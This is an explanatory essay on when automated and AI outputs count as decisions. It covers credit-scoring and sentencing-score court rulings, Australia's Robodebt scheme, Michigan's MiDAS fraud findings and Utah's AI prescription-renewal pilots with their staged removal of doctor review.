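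Traditional Medicare began its own trial of AI-assisted review in January 2026. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, operates in six states and covers selected services, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, but not nursing-home stays. Technology companies screen requests with AI, and a licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, so the clinicians who are meant to check the AI's output are employed by companies that earn more when requests are refused.

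## Credit scores, sentencing scores and a tax letter: what courts count as a decision

The UnitedHealth lawsuit may come down to whether a doctor who signs a denial has decided anything. Courts in the EU, Wisconsin and Australia have ruled on similar questions about systems far simpler than a chatbot. Two were statistical scores, and the third was a letter template into which an official typed a few details. The European court looked at the score's effect on the person, the Wisconsin court at the reasons a judge gave, and the Australian court at whether an official had made up his mind.

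### A credit score that banks nearly always follow

SCHUFA is a German company that tells banks and other businesses how likely people are to pay their debts. Its score is a prediction based on the assumption that a person will behave as others with similar characteristics have. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its methods, but would not disclose which facts it used or how it weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

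The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse refused to act against SCHUFA. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

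In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Software produced the score, so the processing was automated. Whether the score significantly affected the consumer, OQ, depended on how banks used it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score is too low. The CJEU therefore ruled that the score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

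The judges wanted to avoid a gap in protection. Anyone who makes an automated decision under Article 22 must, on request, give the person meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no such explanation. The bank might owe her one but could not give it, because it generally knows only the score. A bank could also arguably escape the duty by having an employee confirm each refusal, so that the decision was not solely automated.

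The GDPR therefore prohibits this kind of scoring unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German statute authorised SCHUFA's scoring. That court had serious doubts, because the statute regulates how businesses use scores but not how agencies calculate them.

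A credit score is an assertion that does not specify an action, but the CJEU can treat it as a decision because of what banks do with it. That does not make the score binding in effect, since banks may follow low scores because the scores are accurate rather than because the banks' own rules forbid exceptions. The CJEU did not need to determine the banks' reason, since the applicant does not get a loan either way.

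The refusal rate can also overstate the score's influence, as the agreement rate did for radiologists. If a bank refuses 95 of every 100 low-scoring applicants but would have refused 90 of those 95 based on their payslips alone, the score changed only five outcomes.

The phrase "draws strongly" came from the Wiesbaden court's question, and the CJEU did not say how strong the reliance must be. A commentary on Mondaq discusses what the phrase means in practice. Refusal in "almost all cases" is evidently enough, but it is unclear whether refusal in 70 per cent of cases would be. The same score could be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to one bank and advice when it goes to another, and SCHUFA may not know how heavily each bank relies on it.

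### What a refused customer can find out

The SCHUFA ruling did not settle how much explanation people can demand, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out. The CJEU addressed that question in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of the agency's automated assessment, even though, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good.

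The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. The judgment, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, requires a clear account of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company must therefore explain its method rather than hand over the algorithm. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that believes the information includes a trade secret must inform an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. SCHUFA's reply to OQ, which gave a score and a broad outline, would probably no longer be enough.

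OQ responded to the refusal as if it rested on a factual mistake, trying to find out what SCHUFA had recorded about her and to have the wrong entries erased. People might be expected to respond to an assertion this way, but the refusal had already taken effect. The right to an explanation makes this response more practical, because it is hard to disprove a claim without knowing its basis.

### A sentencing score with a warning attached

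Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe, designed it to help corrections officials place, supervise and treat offenders. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales, which cover pretrial, general and violent reoffending.

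The report warned that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the scores were relevant to the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, then ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled eleven years, six in prison and five under supervision.

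Loomis argued that using the score violated due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedures. He could not check its accuracy because Northpointe kept its method secret. He also objected that the score described groups of offenders rather than him, and that it took gender into account.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in the COMPAS report, one of which recorded 12 earlier arrests, and he could use other facts to argue that the score was wrong. A score based on group data could still help a judge who weighed it with evidence about the individual. The court also accepted that including gender made the score more accurate, and found no proof that gender had affected the sentence. Loomis's right to check the score was more limited than the one the CJEU later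 gave CK, because he could see the answers and the score but not how COMPAS calculated the score from the answers.

The court did restrict how judges use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. It also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

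Any background report with a COMPAS score must include a written warning that sets out these limits. The warning should add that Northpointe keeps its method secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals, and that studies question whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. It should also say that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

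Chief Justice Roggensack agreed with the result but wrote separately to insist that judges may "consider" COMPAS, meaning weigh the score along with other factors, but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. Her distinction resembles the one between advice and an output that is binding in effect, but it concerns one judge's reasoning, while the CJEU's test can draw on a pattern across many loan applications.

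### Whether a warning can keep a score advisory

Loomis's own sentencing gives some reason for doubt. The judge had a written warning not to use the score to decide on imprisonment, but he cited the score when he ruled out probation. The Supreme Court treated the warning as evidence that he knew the score's limits. It concluded that he had given the score little or no weight, partly because he said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been the same without it.

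The judge may well have been right that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But people cannot always tell what they would have decided without information they have already seen, and the judge was answering a request to reopen a sentence he had imposed himself.

Requiring independent reasons does not stop a score from influencing the sentence either. Suppose the crime and the offender's record could justify four to six years in prison. A judge who is leaning towards four sees a high score and chooses six. The crime and the record still support six, so the written reasons look adequate, even though the judge added two years because of the score. The Wisconsin rules forbid this use of the score, but an appeal court that reads only the reasons would probably not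 notice it.

The score also overlaps with the record because it depends largely on criminal history, as the court noted from Northpointe's guide. The judge said the high scores reinforced what he had already concluded from Loomis's history and crimes, so he may have counted some of the same facts twice. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study made a similar error with the AI's predictions. The court's warning does not mention the overlap between the score and the record.

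Another weakness is that every defendant's report carries the same warning. Like the cards about health chatbots that Zhou and colleagues tested, the warning gives readers reasons to distrust the scores in general but does not help them tell which ones are wrong.

A warning about the individual case might help a judge more than a general statement about group data. The court quotes an explanation from Wisconsin's corrections department that a young, unemployed offender who was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will score medium or high for violence, even if he has never committed a violent offence. The warning could be a note to the judge that this had happened in the case before her.

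Justice Abrahamson, who also agreed with the result, wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She added that the Supreme Court had not understood COMPAS. Its members had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and received few answers, yet the court had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief. Her proposal would make it harder for judges to mention a score only in passing, although they could end up copying a standard paragraph about the tool's flaws.

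### A letter that the official had not read

Joseph Pintarich filed several years of tax returns late, and in November 2014 he owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72. About A$821,000 of this was tax and A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest, and the request went to an official named Ian Celantano.

The two men spoke by telephone in early December and remembered the conversation differently. According to Celantano's notes, Pintarich was to pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich recalled Celantano saying that if he paid by February, "it will all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for this in writing so that he could take it to his bank.

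Celantano typed some details into a computer template, which produced a letter dated 8 December. He did not read it before it went out. In the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described this as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. The office kept claiming the rest of the interest and later told him it had issued the letter in error. In May 2016 it agreed to cancel only part of the interest.

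Pintarich argued that the tax office had already used its power to cancel the interest when it sent the letter, and could not use it again to reach a less generous result. The Federal Court of Australia ruled against him by two votes to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, thought Pintarich had read the letter in the natural way. But they held that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. Celantano had concluded that Pintarich could have until the end of January to pay. He had not reached any conclusion about the interest, and wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The office had therefore made no decision to cancel it. The majority accepted that this might look unfair, but thought such cases were unlikely to arise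 often.

Justice Kerr disagreed. In his view, a court should ask whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. Celantano was handling a request he had authority to grant, and nothing in the letter would have alerted Pintarich to a mistake. Kerr compared the case to one in which an official dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it unread. He added that a court order is still a decision even if it fails to express what the judge intended.

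Kerr also doubted that such cases would stay rare, because agencies increasingly combine human and automated work. If an agency can disown a letter by pointing to what its official was thinking, people cannot safely act on its letters. Pintarich's bank, for example, had lent him money after seeing his letter.

The majority and Kerr disagree roughly as philosophers do over speech acts. The majority looks to the speaker's intentions, while Kerr gives more weight to uptake, or how the hearer understands the words. Searle's account of declarations seems to favour Kerr, since Celantano's position gave him the power to cancel the interest by saying so. But Searle assumes that speakers normally mean what they say, and Celantano did not know what the letter contained.

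The majority's test is hard to apply to systems that involve no official. Some Australian statutes, such as the Business Names Registration Act 2011, solve this problem by treating a computer's decision as the agency's. Without such a provision, it is hard to see whose mental process could make an automatic letter a decision. The majority acknowledged that its general description might not fit every legal issue.

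Pintarich also tried to argue that the letter had created a contract, or that the office could not go back on its word after he had relied on it. All three judges refused to let him raise these arguments for the first time on appeal. The arguments might have suited his situation better, since Moffatt won damages from Air Canada for relying on a false statement without having to show that the airline had decided anything. *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018) reports that Australia's High Court declined to hear a further appeal in October 2018 because the appeal had too little prospect of success.

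### One refused loan under each test

The courts were applying a data protection law, a constitutional right and a tax official's statutory power, so their rulings do not contradict one another. But their tests can give different answers about the same event, such as a bank employee refusing a loan after seeing a low credit score and glancing at the rest of the application.

| Test | What matters | Most useful evidence |
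|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | Whether the lender draws strongly on the score and the result significantly affects the applicant | How often the bank refuses people with low scores |
| Loomis | Whether other factors independently support the outcome | The employee's stated reasons |
| Pintarich, majority | Whether someone reached a conclusion and expressed it | What the employee thought about the application |
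| Pintarich, dissent | Whether the outward act would look like a decision to the world | The refusal letter and the bank's normal practice |

If the bank refuses 98 of every 100 people with such scores, the score is probably an automated decision under the SCHUFA test. The employee may also have noted that the applicant's income was low, which could be enough under the Loomis test. Since he concluded that the bank should refuse the loan, the Pintarich majority would presumably find that he had made a decision.

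The employee supplies the evidence about his own reasoning, so he can make a hasty refusal look considered, but he has much less control over the bank's overall refusal rate. The European test is therefore harder to satisfy just by having an employee sign off, but it works best where an institution handles many similar cases. A judge who sentences a few dozen people a year with COMPAS scores leaves far fewer decisions to examine.

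### Changes to Article 22 in the EU and the UK

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The amendment would clarify that a company that meets the article's conditions may use an automated decision even where a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

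Member states appear to have resisted the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of their first compromise text drops it. The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU laws, took up a second compromise text in April 2026. In separate talks, Parliament and the Council agreed in May on amendments to the EU's AI Act (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

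The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in British law with rules that keep the general prohibition mainly for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations may make other significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling led to the decision. The employee who glanced at the loan application might well not count as meaningfully involved, even though he reached his own conclusion. It is less clear whether a British credit agency makes a decision when it calculates a score. UK courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but need not follow it, because the CJEU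 gave it after the UK left the EU. An agency could therefore still argue that only the lender decides.

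## Robodebt: automated debt notices and the people who received them

Robodebt used a fixed rule, not machine learning. Australia's Department of Human Services used it between 2015 and 2019 to reclaim welfare payments from people whose earnings seemed higher than they had reported. Few automated decisions have left such a full record of what happened to the people affected, and much of it comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her overview of how the scheme worked and why it lasted so long.

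For years, the department had compared the income people reported with the pay their employers declared to the tax office. It treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that did not resolve the mismatch, required the employer to provide more precise pay details before deciding whether to raise a debt.

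Under Robodebt, the same kind of mismatch could lead to a debt without an officer examining the file. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notifications a week, equal to the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year. The comparison of records, previously advisory, now started a process that ended in a binding output unless the recipient stopped it.

### How averaging created false debts

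Australian law bases each fortnight's benefit on what the person earned in that fortnight. Employers, however, gave the tax office a total and a period of employment, and the period could be as vague as the whole financial year. The scheme bridged this gap as follows:

1. The system compared the employer's total with the income the person had reported to the department.
2. If the two differed, the department asked the person to go online and explain.
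3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the employer's stated period. For a full year, that meant 26 fortnights.
4. If the average was more than the person could earn in a fortnight without losing benefit, the system calculated an overpayment and the department demanded the money back.

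Suppose Mia earns A$26,000 from July to December, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims benefit from January to June and correctly reports no earnings. If her employer has reported that she worked the whole financial year, averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no income.

Under an invented rule, Mia gets a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would leave her entitled to A$50, so the system calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. The 10 per cent penalty that the department could add brings this to A$6,435, although Mia owes nothing. If her employer had given the correct dates, the average would have been A$2,000 for the fortnights she worked and there would have been no debt.

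Averaging works well enough for someone who earns the same amount all year. Before Robodebt, officers seldom used it, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the result was reliable. In 2014, the department's own analysis found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of those differences may have been small, so the figure does not mean that 95 per cent of people owed nothing.

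Automation made the problem much bigger but did not create it. In 2015 staff ran a manual version of the scheme, which also used the tax data to raise a debt if the recipient did not respond. An employee applying the same rule to Mia's file would have reached the same false result.

### What the first letter was asking for

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* reproduces the sequence of letters from early 2017: an initial letter, a reminder and a notice of decision. (Centrelink is the department's benefits service.) The department had a separate version of the notice for people who had never been in contact with it.

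The first letter appeared to combine an assertion with a directive. It told recipients what an employer had declared and used phrases such as "You need to tell us". According to Services Australia, the department's successor, a later version of the scheme had a name phrased as an instruction, "Check and Update Past Income". But it is doubtful that recipients had any legal duty to reply, because the department did not present the letters as formal notices under the law that lets it demand information.

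Mia logs on, sees her employer's name and a yearly income of A$26,000, and confirms both because they are correct. She has done what the department asked, but her answer allows the system to average her pay and create a false debt. Holmes found that people confirmed their yearly income in this way without being warned how the department would use it.

The letter was therefore also the first step towards a declaration, and the process continued if the person did not reply. Some people may never have seen the letter, because the department wrote to old postal addresses and to online accounts that former benefit recipients had little reason to check. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact.

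The notice of decision is harder to classify. It contained a claim that the person had been overpaid and a demand for repayment, and the department enforced it as if issuing the notice had created the debt. The department had no legal power to create a debt this way. A debt depended on the person's actual earnings, so a notice based on a wrong average was a false assertion. On the majority's reasoning in *Pintarich*, a notice that no official had considered may not even have been a decision.

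### Why people paid

By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. Officials later defended averaging as a "last resort", which is hard to reconcile with how often it was used.

According to the lawyers' magazine LSJ, Robodebt "effectively shifted the onus" of proof onto recipients. Those who wanted to contest the figures usually needed payslips, some of them about five years old, though the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some recipients were on bad terms with a former employer or too embarrassed to reveal that they had been on benefits.

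Contacting the department was hard too. Staff had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. The website sometimes failed, and recipients had trouble uploading documents. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so someone in Mia's position could know that she had reported her income correctly but not know what she had to disprove.

*Accountability and justice*, the final report of an Australian Senate committee's inquiry into the scheme, estimates that the department raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. Most of them paid at least part of the debt. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people (88 per cent), an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

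The 88 per cent payment rate may overstate obedience, because many of those who paid had little choice. The department deducted money from current recipients' benefits, and it could send debt collectors after former recipients and take their tax refunds. The BBC's *Robodebt* reports that others took out loans, sold their cars or used their savings to pay. Holmes had no doubt that some people paid money they did not owe because they were in no position, practically or psychologically, to prove otherwise. The refund figures do not distinguish these people from those who believed the notice.

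Responses to Robodebt notices bear on the claim that people weigh advisory outputs and obey binding ones. Someone who searches for old payslips is treating the notice as an assertion and trying to refute it. If they can't find the payslips and pay, they may be just as sure that the notice is wrong as someone who found theirs, and differ only in the evidence they kept.

### Who disputed the debts

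The Commonwealth Ombudsman received only 331 complaints about debts from the online system between November 2016 and March 2017, about one for every 300 people who had an averaged debt by late January. That count excludes the evidently many people who complained to the department, a politician or a newspaper instead. As with patients' appeals against insurers, the low number is poor evidence that everyone else accepted the result.

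Some recipients went to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. Several of its members set debts aside because an average alone could not prove what a person had earned. The department then obtained other evidence in each of those cases, as the tribunal had directed, but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could do this without drawing much attention because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

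The Ombudsman's investigation did not stop the scheme either. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Ombudsman received a misleading explanation of that advice and reported in April 2017 that the system complied with legal requirements. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues while preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It called both cases serious corrupt conduct but concluded that there was not enough admissible evidence to refer either official to prosecutors.

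### The harm

By the end of 2016, newspapers had published many accounts of wrong debts, and some people had first heard of theirs from a debt collector. Phoebe Autumn, one of the recipients in SBS News' *'We're not bad people'*, had "no income" when she received a false notice. Holmes wrote that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals". That reaction makes sense, because the penalty implied that the recipient had broken the law by failing to report income, and the department's only evidence for this was the average.

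The inquiry also linked the scheme to at least three suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt scheme*. The Canberra Times quotes Holmes's finding that the scheme was responsible for "heartbreak and harm" to the families of people who took their own lives. People who really had been overpaid also suffered, because they faced sudden demands for money they had spent years earlier and could not find out how much they owed or why.

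### The 2019 ruling and the settlements

Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on averaging. It also consulted the Solicitor-General, who advised in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income throughout the period.

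The government settled Amato's case that November. As part of the settlement, the court declared that averaged income information could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. An official who studied the average carefully would therefore still have had no lawful basis for demanding the money, so the problem went beyond a lack of human oversight.

In 2020 the government announced refunds and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It also settled a class action for A$112 million in compensation. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, more than half of the compensation payments were below A$300 and a quarter were below A$50.

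The royal commission then uncovered evidence that the claimants' lawyers had not had in 2020. The claimants appealed, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Federal Court approved this second settlement in June 2026 (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). About 125,000 people had registered, so the average is A$3,800 each. The government planned to exempt the payments from tax and from income tests for benefits (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). In August the company that had funded the class action appealed over its own share (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

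Refunds, cancelled debts and compensation have now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. The 2015 budget package that included the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, including that the government explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review and generally stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it. Suspending collection would have helped people who were still looking for payslips, but not those who never saw a letter. They needed the department to check their income before it raised a debt.

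### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency had made a similar mistake with its MiDAS system, which it used from 2013 to make fraud findings without human review. When claimants' and employers' records disagreed, the system sent claimants questionnaires, often through online accounts they no longer checked. Claimants who didn't answer in time could be found to have committed fraud and face a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefit. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings from 2013 to 2015 and concluded that 93 per cent were wrong. Unlike the reversal rates for appealed insurance denials, this figure includes people who never challenged the result. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of their right to due process under the state constitution. The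 state agreed later that year to pay US$20 million.

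## Prescription renewals and arbitration awards: AI outputs that take effect

Australia's welfare department enforced its automated debts without a lawful basis, whereas Utah dealt with the law before its AI prescription service opened. In October 2025 the state agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules against Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions, and patients could use the service from around the end of the year. Politico called it the first known American effort to rely on AI alone for renewals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. So far doctors have checked the AI's decisions before they take effect, but the plan is to remove that check in stages.

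### From a pill bottle to the pharmacy

A renewal lets a pharmacist dispense more of a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps. The patient proves her identity through an outside service and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the name, drug and dose, then checks Surescripts, a national prescription database, for anything newer. If it finds a different dose there, the case goes to a doctor.

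The chatbot then asks how and why she takes the drug, whether it works, and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about other medicines, allergies, symptoms, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, the system approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

Complicated or contradictory cases go to a doctor, and the patient can ask for one at any point. The pharmacist can see that the order came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. The doctor who first prescribed the drug gets no alert, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell that doctor, although it sends the renewal to Surescripts.

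Once doctors stop checking first, the AI's approval will be enough for a pharmacist to dispense the drug. Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients whose requests the AI does not clear can have a free video visit with a doctor, so a refusal will not be final. Unlike Michigan's benefit claimants, these patients will not have to overturn an automated finding. Wrong approvals are more worrying than wrong refusals, and patients are unlikely to complain about them because they got what they asked for.

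### Which drugs the AI can renew

The agreement lists 192 drugs and supplements, from blood pressure pills and antidepressants to vitamins. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the pilot, writes in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that the pilot excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion does not cover every drug that calls for lab tests. In the memo, the office names kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes a compulsory blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug also on the list.

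Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs the state's medical licensing board, raised another concern with the Associated Press, pointing out that the list includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Suppose a hospital found an ulcer last month in a man who takes the blood thinner apixaban. His pharmacy record shows only that he has been collecting the drug, so the chatbot will probably not learn about the ulcer unless he mentions it. A doctor with his full medical record could read the hospital's notes.

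The AI office considered requiring access to that record, but instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline. The office cited an estimate that 22.1 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a requirement could shut out many of the people the pilot is meant to help. It also argued that ordinary renewals often involve little review. Clinics work through queues of requests, and a Utah pharmacist may give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval.

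The office admits that these comparisons are limited. A doctor in an emergency department can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. Doctronic uses a text conversation to renew long-term drugs, for which recent changes in a patient's health matter most.

For some riskier drugs, the office proposed more specific safeguards. Doctronic would drop flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Before renewing a blood thinner, the chatbot would have to ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, newly started painkillers such as aspirin, and planned surgery. A yes to any of these would send the request to a doctor, so the safeguard works only if the patient answers correctly.

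### Removing the doctor in stages

Utah has since made a similar agreement with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments. The table compares the review schedule in Doctronic's agreement with Nolla's schedule as given in HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

| When a doctor reviews the AI's decision | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
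| Before the order goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Afterwards, in every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Afterwards, in a monthly sample | 5–10% of renewals | At least 10% of prescriptions |

In the first stage, the AI's approval is advisory, because the order waits for a doctor. From the second stage on, it is binding, and a patient may have been taking the pills for days before a doctor looks at her case. The content of the output, for example "renew for 90 days", can stay the same.

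The pilot could therefore test how people respond to advisory and binding outputs. The state could compare how often doctors object to renewals awaiting their review with how often they object to renewals already sent. If they object less often once renewals go out before review, they may be reluctant to criticise a decision that has already taken effect, or the system may have improved by then. The fairest comparison would give doctors the same cases and vary only whether they believe the renewal has been sent.

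Under the signed agreement, doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients, whatever drugs they take. Becker's Hospital Review and Medical Economics both report instead that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, which would mean 2,250 reviews across the agreement's nine classes. The class that includes blood thinners has five of the 192 entries on the agreement's drug list. If each patient renewed one drug and requests were spread evenly over the list, doctors would review only six or seven renewals in that class before the AI could act alone. For the second stage, the agreement requires a check of all cases, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check of 10 per cent.

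### The licensing board asks for a halt

Eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. Their letter is dated 20 April, although the Associated Press dates it to March. The members had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. They argued that every renewal requires a new clinical judgement, because otherwise a patient can spend years on a drug that no longer suits her.

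The state refused the next day. Its main reason, given in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), was that a doctor was approving every renewal. Officials added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the state could change or cancel the pilot, and that the board has only an advisory role.

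The main reason is a good answer to the fear that patients were in danger in April, but it doesn't address the later stages, in which the AI would renew prescriptions before any doctor reviewed them. In a June letter, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz, a doctor, told Politico that the system does more checks than a typical visit and is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". In July, Perrone reported that doctors were still reviewing every order and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first stage and that the AI office had set up a working group with the board. The agreement's initial term was 12 months from 24 October 2025, and it could be extended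 once, by up to a year.

### How often doctors agree with Doctronic

Doctronic told the state in its application that its AI's treatment plans had matched those of doctors in 99.2 per cent of cases. The figure comes from the company's own study of 500 urgent-care video or telephone consultations, in which the task was to diagnose new complaints. Deciding whether someone should stay on a drug is a different task, because it can depend on earlier results, such as a kidney test, that may not be needed to treat a new infection.

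The study's other main figure also makes the 99.2 per cent hard to interpret. The AI's top diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81 per cent of cases and differed in about 95 cases, but the treatment plans differed in only four cases. So in at least 91 cases, the AI and the doctor disagreed about the most likely illness but had matching plans. Many minor illnesses have the same treatment, but the researchers may also have used a generous standard for a match.

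In the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests and passed the other 28 to a doctor. The reviewing doctor accepted about 66 of the 72 recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other six or seven. A second doctor then reviewed those, which brought the number accepted by at least one doctor to about 70. Doctors thought that about nine of the 28 requests passed to them had not needed a doctor's review.

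This procedure could only raise the approval rate, because the second doctor saw only cases that the first had questioned. A second doctor might also have questioned some of the other 66. Still, according to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, which suggests that many of the disagreements were ordinary differences between doctors.

The larger problem is that the doctors judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If that information omitted an ulcer, the doctor would probably approve the renewal just as the AI did, and the case would count as agreement. The reviewers also work for Doctronic, and reviewers who see an AI's answer first tend to defer to it, which is known as automation bias. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

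After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

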